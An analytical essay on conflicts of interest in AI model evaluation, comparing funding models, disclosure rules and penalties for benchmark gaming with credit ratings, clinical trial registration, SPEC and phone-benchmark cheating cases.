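The mildest reform is to keep charging developers but make the fee independent of the result. In 2008 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, reached an agreement with credit rating agencies that required issuers to pay upfront, whether or not they accepted the rating.

The effect is easy to see in Bolton and colleagues' model. If the agency collects the fee, f, whatever it reports, then after a bad test result its payoffs are:

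- Report "bad": f + L
- Report "good": f + (1 − ad)L

Here L is the agency's future profits and ad is the chance that a lie is discovered. Lying now brings in no extra money and carries an expected loss of adL, so the agency tells the truth.

Repeat business can restore the pressure to inflate ratings, as Bolton and colleagues concede. If F is the value of the future business the agency would lose by giving this issuer a bad rating, lying is profitable when F > adL. In the earlier example, the expected loss was 27, so the agency would still profit from lying for a client whose future business is worth 30, even if that client never pays for a particular rating. Arena's customers already pay regardless of the result, so an upfront fee would change little there.

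Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), also argue that auditors' fees must not depend on the results, but that this is not enough. Their proposal covers audits of AI companies' safety and security claims, but its terms also suit commercial leaderboards. Lead auditors would own no shares in the company they audit. Auditing firms would keep audits separate from consulting and avoid getting a material share of their revenue from any one client. Staff would have to wait before moving between an auditor and an AI company, and standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor.

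In other fields, the usual limit on revenue from one client is 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An evaluator funded only by developers would need at least ten clients to meet the 10% limit, or seven for the 15% limit. Few companies build the most advanced AI models, and Brundage and colleagues accept that the limit for AI may have to be higher. At Arena's sales rate in June 2026, a 10% limit would let it earn up to $10 million a year from any one customer.

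The separation from consulting would affect Arena more, because a strict version could stop it from selling private evaluations to the developers it ranks. The Indian evidence supports such a rule, but Strausz's model gives a reason for caution, because an evaluator with less income has less to lose from a scandal.

### Charging readers

If readers fund an evaluator through subscriptions, developers have no fee to withhold. The S&P evidence suggests that this makes ratings less generous. Strobl and Xia, whom Duflo and colleagues cite, found evidence of the same effect by comparing two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake.

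Readers can be biased too. An investor who owns a bond gains from a high rating, and one betting against it gains from a low rating. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises research in which clients' positions biased participants' ratings. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. The researchers describe their evidence as preliminary. An AI evaluator could face similar pressure from a large subscriber that had just signed a long contract with one developer and wanted to justify its choice.

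Scores are also hard to sell by subscription because they are easy to copy. Readers have little reason to pay for a ranking that is already public. If a platform restricts its ranking to subscribers, journalists and small buyers lose a free source of information, and developers can still quote flattering results from elsewhere. It is more practical to publish results for free and sell readers detailed analysis, as Arena and Artificial Analysis already do.

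In *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, Lucas (2023) accepts that competition for issuers' business has inflated ratings, but argues that removing this incentive would not be enough to make them accurate. An evaluator that gains nothing from inflated scores may still have little reason to spend money on better ones. Consistent with his argument, reported pollution jumped when Gujarat's auditors began to earn more for accuracy.

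### Pooling the developers' money

Another approach is to stop evaluated parties from choosing their evaluators. Mathis and colleagues proposed a "platform-pays" system for credit ratings, in which the issuer pays a platform, such as a securities exchange, that chooses and pays the rating agency. The issuer then can't reward a lenient agency by hiring it again. Gujarat's new system worked in much the same way, with the researchers in the role of the exchange.

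AI has no obvious equivalent of a neutral exchange. Large cloud companies sell access to models from many developers, so they could require independent scores for every model they list. But Microsoft has a financial stake in OpenAI and Amazon has one in Anthropic, so both would have an interest in the results.

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that leading AI companies each pay a fixed share of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a new common fund, which would select and pay independent assessors. They suggest a share of 0.05%, or about $10 million to $50 million each for companies that spend between $19 billion and $100 billion. They compare this with what large American companies pay for financial audits.

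An independent nonprofit would run the fund, set standards for assessors, move them to a different company after a set period, and give them a protected way to report interference. Five contributors would provide between $50 million and $250 million a year. Even the lower figure is half of Arena's annual sales rate in June 2026, so the fund could support several substantial evaluators.

Developers could still try to influence the fund. Koivula and Tlaie propose that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, bring together the founding members and supply the first money. If contributions were voluntary, a large contributor could threaten to leave. A company that paid $50 million into a $150 million fund could cut the fund's budget by a third by leaving. A compulsory levy would remove that threat, but it would require a law.

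Developers might also influence which tests the fund supports. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) models a developer that can spend effort on shifting a benchmark towards the abilities in which its models excel. The developer's incentive to do so grows as the score becomes more important and the design process becomes easier to influence. It can benefit without anyone altering a result if the benchmark includes more questions that suit its models.

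A pooled fund is better at stopping one developer from buying favourable treatment than at stopping all of them from seeking easier tests. That makes it less risky for rankings than for safety assessments. Only one developer can rank first, so each has a reason to object when the fund favours a rival. But every developer can pass an easy safety assessment, and none would gain by complaining about it.

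### Donors and governments

If developers stop paying, someone else has to cover the cost. Esposito and Zhang argue that private evaluators already invest too little in accurate benchmarks, because buyers, regulators and researchers benefit from a good benchmark without paying for it. Let V(B) be the value to society of a benchmark with validity B, and let C(I) be the cost of investing I in it. Society as a whole would want to maximise:

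V(B) − C(I)

The evaluator captures only a fraction, α, of that value, so it maximises:

αV(B) − C(I)

Because the evaluator captures only a share α of the benefit, with α below 1, it invests too little. If an investment of $I million produces a benefit of $20√I million, the best investment for society is $100 million. An evaluator that captures half of the benefit would invest $25 million, and one that captures a fifth would invest only $4 million.

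The shortfall grows as AI models improve, because only very difficult questions separate the best models, and few experts can write and check them. In data from micro1, which recruits professionals for AI evaluation, the premium over normal pay was about 28 percentage points higher for workers on the hardest quarter of tasks than for those on the easiest quarter. A ban on developer payments could therefore remove one reason to tolerate gaming but also leave less money for detecting it.

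Donations can fill some of the gap. METR relies on them, so a developer can't punish it by cancelling a contract. But donors have their own priorities, and their support is hard to predict. Nonprofit evaluators are also small. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that METR had 21 to 50 staff and that Apollo Research, another nonprofit evaluator, had 15 to 20.

Government funding could support more evaluation. The same paper reports that Britain's AI Security Institute had over 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding. Esposito and Zhang call for public testing institutes with legal protection from the companies they evaluate. The institutes would keep their current test questions secret but publish how they produce and check them. NIST has long tested face recognition software in a similar way, by running developers' programs on images that the developers never see.

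A government tester doesn't need to please paying customers, but it may face political pressure, for example to favour a national company. According to Brundage and colleagues, governments rarely publish their AI assessments, and Britain's institute stands out for how much it releases. Unpublished tests may help a government make decisions, but they don't let anyone else check developers' claims.

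### Evaluators still need access

An evaluator that takes no money from developers may still soften its findings to keep early access to their models. Brundage and colleagues warn of this among safety assessors, who may also need the developer's internal records of a model's training or a version of the model without its safety restrictions. Losing access to the next major model could hurt a nonprofit as much as losing a large customer would hurt a commercial platform.

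This pressure is weakest for public leaderboards of released models and strongest for pre-release safety assessments, the kind of work donors and governments mostly fund. Replacing developers' money with other funding therefore achieves least for these assessments, where evaluators most need inside access.

A legal right of access would address the problem more directly. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes part of the way. Companies that sign it must undergo independent external evaluation, provided they can find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary, and when Brundage and colleagues wrote, neither Meta nor the Chinese developers had signed. A company that has to admit a qualified evaluator may still choose a lenient one, unless someone else makes the choice, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

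## What disclosure can and cannot correct

Replacing the money evaluators get from developers takes time and may require a law. Publishing more is cheaper, and a platform can do it under its present funding. Critics of AI leaderboards have asked evaluators to publish every test run, their financial and other ties to developers, and their methods and test data. Each disclosure addresses a different problem. A record of every run stops a developer from showing only its best result. With a statement of ties, readers can see whom the evaluator might want to please, and published methods let outsiders check whether the test works. A platform that names all its customers could still publish one good result and withhold 26 poor ones.

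### Why poor results stay hidden

If all the variants a developer tested were identical, a reader who knew how many there were could allow for luck. But real variants differ in strength, and the number alone doesn't show by how much.

The full list of scores lets readers estimate how much of the winner's lead is luck. Suppose 27 variants receive 3,000 votes each and their scores have a standard deviation of 12 points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6.3, so the variants' true strengths have a standard deviation of √(12² − 6.3²), or about 10.2. Roughly 72% of the winner's lead over the average variant is then real (10.2² / 12²), so a reader should subtract about 7 points from an expected lead of 24.

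Certifiers often keep such lists private because their clients want them to. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole point out in *Fear of Rejection?* (2008) that the seller usually chooses the certifier, so a certifier that announces rejections loses applicants. Scientific journals and bond rating agencies usually don't disclose rejections, while the companies that run college entrance exams report a student's earlier attempts. In bond rating, an issuer that disliked a proposed rating could pay the agency a "break-up fee" for its work, and the agency might never publish the rating.

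*The Ownership of Ratings* (Faure-Grimaud, Peyrache and Quesada, 2009) studies when a certifier will let clients own their ratings, which means deciding whether anyone else sees them. It finds that this happens only if clients are unsure of their own quality beforehand and the market can't see who has asked for a rating. If the market could see the request, it would take silence afterwards as a sign of a poor result. The paper also finds that competition between certifiers can reduce the information that reaches the market.

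Private tests of AI models meet both conditions. A developer doesn't know how voters will respond to a new variant, and a code name conceals who made it. A platform could remove the second condition by announcing each test when it began, so that readers could draw their own conclusions from a missing score.

### What trial registration changed in medicine

Medical researchers have tried this remedy by registering trials. A large drug trial measures many outcomes, and researchers who choose among them afterwards can usually find one that looks good. Registration requires them to state publicly, before they have the results, which outcome will decide whether the treatment worked. The main American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000.

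*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published later. Researchers had registered all of the later trials in advance and none of the earlier ones.

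Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular outcome. Without registration, researchers could have presented some of those findings as the main result, which would have brought the success rate much closer to the earlier one.

The study compares two periods, so it can't separate the effect of registration from everything else that changed. Ordinary care for heart disease improved over those decades, which left less room for a new drug to help, and researchers may have tested the most promising treatments first. Kaplan and Irvin found no change in how often trials used a placebo and no link between industry co-funding and success, but other explanations remain possible. The year 2000 is also an imprecise dividing line, because leading journals made registration a condition of publication only in 2005 and an American law extended the duty to register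 in 2007. Registration probably explains some of the 49-point fall, but these figures can't show how much.

An AI registry would record the model version, the test, the software set-up and the main measure before each run. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol for planning AI evaluations, already includes pre-registration, partly so that readers can see whether the analysis led evaluators to revise their goals. The protocol is for teams that build AI tools or adapt existing models, and a developer preparing a launch does not have to use it.

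Medical journals can refuse to publish an unregistered trial, but an AI developer announces its scores on its own website. A platform that runs the tests itself has similar power to a journal, because it knows about every variant tested and can refuse to list a model if the developer won't agree to have the results published. When developers run a public benchmark on their own computers, only they know how many attempts they made.

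### Would developers test elsewhere?

A platform that published every result might lose developers to one that didn't. Farhi and colleagues' model shows how this could leave readers worse informed.

In an invented example, half of all products are worth 100 to buyers and the rest are worth 20. A strict certifier approves only the products worth 100, while an easy one approves both kinds. Sellers don't know which kind they have and can use only one certifier per period. A sale next period is worth 90% as much to them as a sale this period. If every seller went straight to the easy certifier, buyers would pay the average value, 60.

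Suppose first that rejections stay secret. A seller can try the strict certifier and fall back on the easy one if the product fails. Half the time the product sells for 100, and half the time it sells for 60 a period later, which is worth 54 today. The average is 77, so every seller tries the strict certifier. Buyers eventually realise that a product with only the easy certificate has failed the strict test. They then know the quality of every product, and they pay 20 for the ones that failed.

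If rejections are public, a seller that fails the strict test can later get only 20, which is worth 18 today. Trying the strict certifier first then brings in 59 on average, while going straight to the easy one brings in 60. So all the sellers choose the easy certifier, and buyers can no longer tell good products from poor ones.

This result holds only if the delay hurts sellers, who would otherwise earn the same from either strategy, and if buyers understand what the easy certificate means. Trusting buyers would keep paying 60 for rejected products worth 20, so secrecy would harm them. Farhi and colleagues also assume that certifiers carry out whatever disclosure policy they announce.

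The objection applies more strongly to an AI platform when developers have good alternatives to it. No other voting site offers a rank as well known as Arena's, so Arena could probably publish the number of variants behind each score without losing many developers. A small benchmark organisation runs a greater risk of losing them, because they can quote a different benchmark instead.

A platform could also limit what it publishes. If a variant never leads to a public model, the developer makes no claim to readers about it, so its score matters less. The platform could wait until a developer advertises a rank and then publish the scores of all the variants the developer tested in, say, the previous six months. A fixed period would stop the developer from leaving out weaker variants by calling them separate projects.

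Another answer is to apply the same disclosure rule to every evaluator. In June 2008 the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed requiring rating agencies to publish all their ratings and any later changes. Under a common rule, developers could not avoid disclosure by switching platforms, though they could still test privately on their own computers.

Publication also wouldn't remove the benefit that LMArena claimed for private testing, because a developer that tests 27 variants could still release the best one.

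### The FrontierMath contract

The FrontierMath benchmark shows why readers need to know about an evaluator's ties to a developer, and why knowing the funder's name isn't enough. Epoch AI announced the benchmark, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. The next month OpenAI presented a new model, o3, that solved just over 25% of them. Earlier models such as GPT-4 and Gemini had solved less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025).

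OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, and Epoch needed its permission to say so publicly. Epoch asked for permission before the November announcement and received it shortly before OpenAI presented o3. It then updated its paper and announced the partnership. In January 2025 one of Epoch's contractors complained on the forum LessWrong that mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about OpenAI's role. In a reply to the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, called the lack of openness a mistake and wrote that "in hindsight we should have negotiated harder" for the right to tell contributors.

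Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the questions and solutions, except for a holdout of 50 problems that Epoch was still finalising. OpenAI would get only the questions for those. Epoch could test any model and publish the results, but it couldn't show the problems to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.

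In the statement, Epoch also qualified its earlier explanation. Besiroglu had written that the contract prevented Epoch from disclosing the source of the funding. Epoch now said it could have told contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, and should have done so more systematically. It promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to publish the same information without waiting to be asked. By then, OpenAI had commissioned another set of even harder problems.

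The terms show that OpenAI had access to most of the answers, which a plain funding notice would have left out. Readers could learn in December that OpenAI had sponsored the test, but Epoch did not explain this access until January. The terms don't show that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, but a developer's access to the answers affects how much a high score proves, whatever the evaluator's motives.

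The planned holdout might also fail to reveal a moderate advantage from seeing the answers. If a model solves about 25% of the problems, its scores on a group of 250 and a group of 50 could differ by up to about 13 percentage points through chance alone. Repeating the comparison with several models would help.

### When readers know about the conflict

Disclosing a conflict of interest assumes that readers will know how much to discount what they are told. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Participants guessed the value of jars of coins, which they could see only briefly and from a distance. Advisers could study the jars closely and sent each guesser a suggested value. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high. The guessers knew about the incentive for high guesses in one condition but not in the other.

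| How advisers earned money | Average suggestion | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| High guesses, undisclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure made the guessers more sceptical, and they guessed about $6 below the suggestion instead of about $3. But the advisers had raised their suggestions by $4, so the guesses still ended up higher than when the conflict was secret. The researchers suggest that advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, or may feel freer to mislead people who have been warned.

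Later work shows that disclosure can help when advisers are able to avoid the conflict of interest. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) reports three experiments with real money in which advisers could accept or refuse a payment that would give them a reason to mislead. Advisers were more likely to refuse the payment if they would have to disclose the conflict.

If AI evaluators behave the same way, a duty to publish ties would work best on the ties they can avoid. An evaluator might refuse a developer's grant, or insist on keeping the answers to its test, to avoid disclosing an arrangement that would look bad. But it has to depend on developers for access to unreleased models, so disclosure would do less to reduce that pressure. The coin experiment is only a rough guide to leaderboards, because its advisers could name any figure they liked, while a voting site's scores come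 from its users.

Baghai and Becker found that Indian credit rating agencies favoured issuers that paid them for other services, even though the agencies had to disclose the payments. Disclosure evidently did not remove the bias, but it let the researchers find and measure it. To do so, they needed the amounts paid as well as the payers' names. An outsider who knows only that Arena works with OpenAI, Google and xAI can't test whether bigger customers get better treatment.

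Bansal and Maini suggest that private evaluators publish a "Financial Incentive Statement" declaring any potential conflicts of interest. They take the idea from finance, where rules require firms to put barriers between divisions whose interests conflict. Bansal and Maini don't specify what the statement should contain, but to be useful it would at least need to give the share of the evaluator's income that comes from each developer it ranks, any stake that developers or their investors own in the evaluator, and any access they have to test material.

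### Checking a test without giving away the answers

Outsiders can find faults in a benchmark only if they can examine it, but publishing it lets developers train on it. The problems in SWE-bench Verified were public, so OpenAI could show that many had faulty tests, but models had also memorised some of the solutions. The restrictions on access to FrontierMath make it harder for developers other than OpenAI to train on its problems, but they also stop independent mathematicians from checking the questions without OpenAI's consent.

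ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department, proposes openness about everything except material that would help someone misuse a model or spoil the test. An evaluator should always publish:

- the purpose of the test and the uses it is meant to inform
- how it measured the result
- the exact model version and settings
- the limits of the result, including its statistical uncertainty
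- any relationship with the developer.

To show why uncertainty matters, the guidance gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its score on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 89%, so another model that answers 87 correctly isn't clearly better.

ISED advises evaluators to hold back much of the test data, since developers can use even a partial release to generate similar training material. How much to hold back is an open question. Evaluators can give more detail to government bodies and other trusted institutions than to the public, and can compare a model's results on the released and secret questions to look for contamination. The weakness is that readers have to trust the institution that sees the secret questions.

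Evaluators could also release a small random sample of questions and retire them from the test. If 30% of the questions were faulty, as OpenAI estimated for SWE-bench Pro, a sample of 20 would contain six faulty questions on average and almost certainly at least one. If only 5% were faulty, the sample would have a 36% chance of containing none. So a small sample can expose a badly made test but may miss a few errors. Someone other than the evaluator should draw the sample, so that the evaluator can't release only its best questions.

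Most published AI scores fall far short of this standard, even where secrecy would serve no purpose. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results from 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. Where a developer and an outside group had both reported a result, the developers had supplied none of these settings and the outside groups had supplied 16.6%.

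Only one organisation had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, so readers had nothing to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Different settings can produce such gaps without any gaming, but readers can't tell whether settings explain a gap if nobody publishes them.

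An Evaluation Card combines the available information about a model, a benchmark and a test run, and marks what is missing. For example, a reader who sees that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on "MATH" can trace the figure to a particular 500-question version of that benchmark. The system takes its data from existing public sources, so it can expose a gap without the developer's help, but it records only published results. Reuel and colleagues leave it to separate registration systems to record commitments made before a test, so a card for the best of 27 variants could look complete while omitting the other 26.

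### Who would enforce the rules

The most detailed rules on evaluators' independence come from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network that the nonprofit evaluator Transluce founded and chairs. Its founding members include METR and the research institute RAND. Transluce's *Governance* page dates the forum's first standard, AEF-1, to 4 December 2025 and describes it as including a checklist for independent third-party evaluations. Dave and colleagues report that AEF-1 covers access to models, pay that depends on the findings, and when evaluators should withdraw because of a conflict of interest.

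AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) goes further for outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. It asks that AI companies neither own nor govern these evaluators, and that the evaluators have no other significant business with the companies and accept no reward that depends on their findings. It also asks the evaluators to disclose conflicts, their methods and findings, the nature of their access and the terms of the evaluation. If the same conditions applied to public rankings, Scale AI would fail because it sells training data to developers. Arena would pass or fail depending on whether private evaluations count as other significant business.

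These conditions combine disclosure with prohibitions, which makes sense if disclosure alone may not remove bias. But a list of ties covers only what its definitions include. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also objects that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a developer's competitor but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling them, and that it lets evaluators' donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

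Wider definitions could close most of these gaps. Disclosure is less able to fix another of Bak-Coleman's complaints, that evaluators may soften a report in the hope of being invited back. Every evaluator that needs a developer's cooperation has that motive, so readers would learn little about any particular evaluator from its declaration.

None of the main proposals has a strong enforcer yet:

| Proposal | What it would reveal | Who could enforce it |
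|---|---|---|
| Financial Incentive Statement | An evaluator's financial ties | Bansal and Maini name nobody; large buyers could ask for it |
| AEF-1 | Access, pay terms and conflicts | Evaluators adopt it voluntarily; developers and regulators could require it |
| Evaluation Cards | Settings and documentation behind published scores | Nobody has to complete a card, but the public tool exposes gaps |
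| ISED guidance | Purpose, methods, uncertainty and ties | It is advice, which government evaluators could apply to their own work |
| PREP-Eval | Plans made before a test | Nobody; a platform could require a plan before testing |

The European Union is probably closest to making such rules binding. The European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of AEF-1, according to Dave and colleagues. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports the results of the office's workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence. If the office defined independence, signatories of the EU's code of practice could have to choose evaluators who met the definition. The requirement would cover safety assessments of the most capable models, but not commercial leaderboards.

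In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. That body could require full disclosure for accreditation and withdraw accreditation from an evaluator that left something out. It would have little influence over a platform like Arena unless buyers or developers cared whether the platform was accredited.

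Large buyers, such as companies and government departments that use scores to choose a model, could themselves refuse to consider any score published without the number of variants tested, the settings used and the evaluator's income from the developer. Developers would then have a commercial reason to use platforms that publish this information, which would weaken their threat to test elsewhere.

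## Who should bear the cost when gaming is found?

A platform that finds a gamed score can announce it, correct it quietly, or do nothing. An announcement shows that the platform's own test failed, and it may anger a developer that buys other services from the platform. Most of the benefit goes to readers, who avoid a poor choice, and to rival developers, who move up the ranking.

Silence is risky if someone else may find the same problem. Let A be what the platform loses by announcing the gaming itself, and B what it loses if outsiders later reveal that it knew and kept quiet. If e is the chance that they do, announcing is cheaper when

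A < e × B

If announcing the gaming would cost a platform $5 million in lost business and an exposed cover-up would cost it $20 million, the platform expects to lose less by announcing once the chance of exposure passes 25%. Platforms should therefore be most willing to announce gaming that outsiders have already noticed, because exposure is then close to certain.

### Where the loss can fall

In a hypothetical example, a developer gains $10 million by gaming a score, and readers lose $12 million by choosing its model over better ones. There is a 20% chance that someone finds out, in which case the developer loses its gain. The platform could prevent the gaming with a check costing $1 million.

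| Who covers the readers' loss if the gaming comes to light | Developer's expected profit from gaming | Platform's reason to buy the check |
|---|---|---|
| Readers themselves | $8m | None, apart from its reputation |
| Developer | $5.6m | None, apart from its reputation |
| Platform | $8m | Avoids an expected bill of $2.4m |
| Insurer | $8m | Depends on whether the check lowers its premium |

Readers usually bear the loss today. Making the developer compensate them seems fair, but it wouldn't stop the gaming in this example, because the developer would pay only one time in five.

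If the platform has to pay, the check is worth buying, but the platform also has less reason to announce any gaming that the check misses. If it owes readers $12 million whoever reveals the problem, the cost of disclosing it (A) rises to $17 million and the cost of being exposed (B) rises to $32 million. Staying silent then has the lower expected cost unless the chance of exposure is above 53%. Waiving the payment for gaming that the platform reports itself would lower that threshold to 16%.

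An insurer could cover readers' losses for a premium of at least $2.4 million. With a flat premium, the platform would save nothing by buying the check, so the insurer would have to charge less to platforms that test carefully.

### How large a penalty must be

Let G be the developer's gain from gaming, d the chance of detection and P the penalty on top of losing the gain. The developer keeps G with probability 1 − d and pays P with probability d. Gaming is unprofitable if

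(1 − d)G < dP

which gives

P > G × (1 − d)/d

If a developer gains 10 from gaming and has a 20% chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed 40 to deter gaming. This assumes that a developer who is caught keeps none of the gain. A developer exposed late may already have won customers or investment. If it keeps a share k of the gain, the penalty must exceed G × [(1 − d)/d + k], where G is the gain and d is the chance of detection.

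| Chance of detection | Penalty needed if the developer keeps nothing | Penalty needed if it keeps half | Penalty needed if it keeps everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 190 | 195 | 200 |
| 20% | 40 | 45 | 50 |
| 50% | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |

Raising the chance of detection from 20% to 50% cuts the necessary penalty by three-quarters when the developer keeps nothing.

Removal from a leaderboard is often far too weak to deter gaming. When Arena removes a model that doesn't match the public version until it can test that version, the developer loses a place it didn't earn, but the further penalty, P, is close to zero. A developer that cared only about profit would still gain by trying to game its score unless it was certain to be caught.

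A lasting ban penalizes the developer because it also loses the place it could have earned honestly. If that place were worth $2 million a month, a ban would have to last 20 months to cost the developer $40 million. Few AI models stay competitive that long, so the ban would have to cover the developer's later models too. Leaving those models out would make the leaderboard less useful to readers, which gives the platform a reason to end the ban early. Bad publicity can add to the penalty, as Meta found with Llama 4, but a platform can't control how much.

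Deterring gaming takes a larger penalty when the platform sometimes punishes honest developers by mistake. If an honest developer is wrongly penalized with probability w, the penalty must exceed G × (1 − d)/(d − w). With w at 5% in the main example, the threshold rises from 40 to about 53, and each honest developer loses about 2.7 on average. A platform that imposes heavy penalties therefore needs strong proof, which is hard to get for several kinds of gaming.

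### SPEC and Intel's compiler

Computer benchmarks had these problems long before AI leaderboards did. In February 2024, the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a consortium of technology companies and research institutions, added a warning to thousands of scores for computers with Intel processors, according to ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024). TechSpot's *Intel appears to have pulled a fast one on benchmark tests* put the number at about 2,600 and attributed the discovery to an internal SPEC audit.

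The scores came from SPEC CPU 2017, a set of real programs that testers run and time. A compiler translates each program into instructions for the processor, and Intel makes both compilers and processors. In its note on a Dell server tested in December 2022, SPEC (2022) ruled that the compiler had used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to speed up one of the ten programs, a method with little use outside the test.

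Intel gained only a little from this. SPEC multiplies the ten results and takes the tenth root, so a trick that made one program look 50% faster would raise the overall score by about 4%. ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compared a server from the affected generation with a newer one that used a later compiler. The newer server was faster on nine of the ten programs and slower on the disputed one. The article estimated Intel's overall gain at a single-digit percentage.

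SPEC said it would publish no more results that used the optimisation but would leave the old ones in its database "for historical reference". TechSpot described the results as invalid, which is stronger than SPEC's wording. The Dell server still has its score of 413, with no estimate of what it would have scored without the optimisation.

The warning also came late. Intel had already dropped the optimisation from the compiler that testers generally used for its next generation of processors, so SPEC's ban had little effect on Intel. ServeTheHome suspected that SPEC had known about the problem for some time. For about a year before the warning, customers had been using the inflated scores to choose servers, and the warning did not compensate them.

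The companies that SPEC scores also pay for its work. Members of its main benchmarking group pay $2,500 to join and $9,500 a year, and can publish unlimited results. Non-members pay $500 for each SPEC CPU 2017 result, according to SPEC's submission rules. SPEC lists Intel, its rival AMD and the server makers Dell and HPE among its members.

No member pays enough in dues to have much financial leverage, although a processor benchmark would be less useful without Intel's cooperation. AMD also had a reason to want the warning, since ServeTheHome found no AMD results among those affected. Some of the immediate harm fell on server makers such as Dell, whose results now carry a warning about a compiler that Intel wrote.

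### Phones that recognised the test

UL Solutions, a product-testing company, makes 3DMark, an app that measures how well a device runs games. In September 2018 the technology site AnandTech reported that several Huawei phones were producing inflated scores. UL (2018) tested the phones with the public app and a private version that ran the same tests. The public app gave scores up to 47% higher, because the phones detected the app's name and switched to a hidden performance mode. UL removed four models from its ranking, three after its own tests and one on AnandTech's evidence.

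The next day, UL softened its position in a joint statement with Huawei (UL, 2018). It called the removal temporary and promised to restore the scores once Huawei let all users turn on the performance mode. UL also commended Huawei and said it looked forward to developing its next tests with the company. It had upheld its rule while trying to keep a large manufacturer's goodwill. The current version of UL Solutions' *Benchmark Rules and Guidelines* still lists the four phones as delisted.

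The same trick reappeared in 2026. A YouTuber called Saityo noticed odd scores for the REDMAGIC 11 Pro, a gaming phone. UL Solutions' *3DMark delisting of REDMAGIC 11 Pro phones* (2026) reports that the public app gave scores up to 24% higher than a renamed private version. UL found no way to turn off the faster mode during the test, and parts of the phone's surface got hotter than 50°C. The manufacturer told Android Authority that users should decide how to balance power and heat. UL's rules allow performance modes only if they are optional and off by default.

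Geekbench, another benchmark, imposes a harsher penalty. In March 2022 it removed four generations of Samsung's flagship phones, the Galaxy S10 to S22, from its Android chart. Samsung had been slowing down games and other apps, identified by name, but not the main benchmarks. According to Android Authority's *Geekbench bans multiple Samsung flagships for 'benchmark manipulation'* (2022), Geekbench's removals are permanent, so the phones would stay off the chart even after Samsung gave users control of the slowdowns.

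A permanent ban is a heavier penalty than UL's conditional ban, which rewards a repair, but it removes one reason for a manufacturer to repair phones it has already sold. Neither ban has stopped gaming. UL's list of delisted devices includes products from Samsung, HTC, HP and Oppo, and more than one generation of phone each from HTC and Huawei. The list doesn't show how many other manufacturers the threat of removal deterred.

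Technology companies help pay for UL's benchmarks through a membership scheme. UL Solutions' *Benchmark Development Program* promises that all members in the same tier pay the same fee and that nobody can buy extra influence. It also tells prospective members they can "ensure that new benchmark workloads highlight the strengths of your technology". The document does not name the members, so it is unclear whether UL was punishing its own clients. Geekbench's maker, Primate Labs, sells licences for its software. In both cases the manufacturer lost its ranking, and people who already owned the phones no longer had a valid score to compare.

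UL's private app is a cheap form of back-check that AI evaluators could copy. They could send some test questions through an ordinary customer account, so the developer couldn't identify the evaluator from the account. A model might still recognise a well-known test from its questions.

### Warnings on Yelp and deletions on Amazon

Yelp, which publishes customers' reviews of local businesses, puts a public warning on a business's page when it has evidence that someone offered rewards for reviews, or when it detects a surge of suspicious praise. Yelp's *Trust & Safety Report 2023* counts 688 such warnings that year. Yelp reported 547 in 2024, when it also added a history of past warnings to business pages. The fall could mean that fewer businesses cheated or that Yelp caught fewer of them.

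Yelp may be warning readers about businesses that advertise with it, but each advertiser brings in little of its revenue. Yelp had 509,000 paying advertising locations and $371 million of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly $730 for each location (Yelp, 2026). Even if every business that received a warning in 2024 had been an average advertiser and had left, Yelp would have lost about $1.6 million a year at that rate, or 0.1% of its revenue. An AI platform with a handful of large customers would risk far more of its revenue by publishing a warning about one of them.

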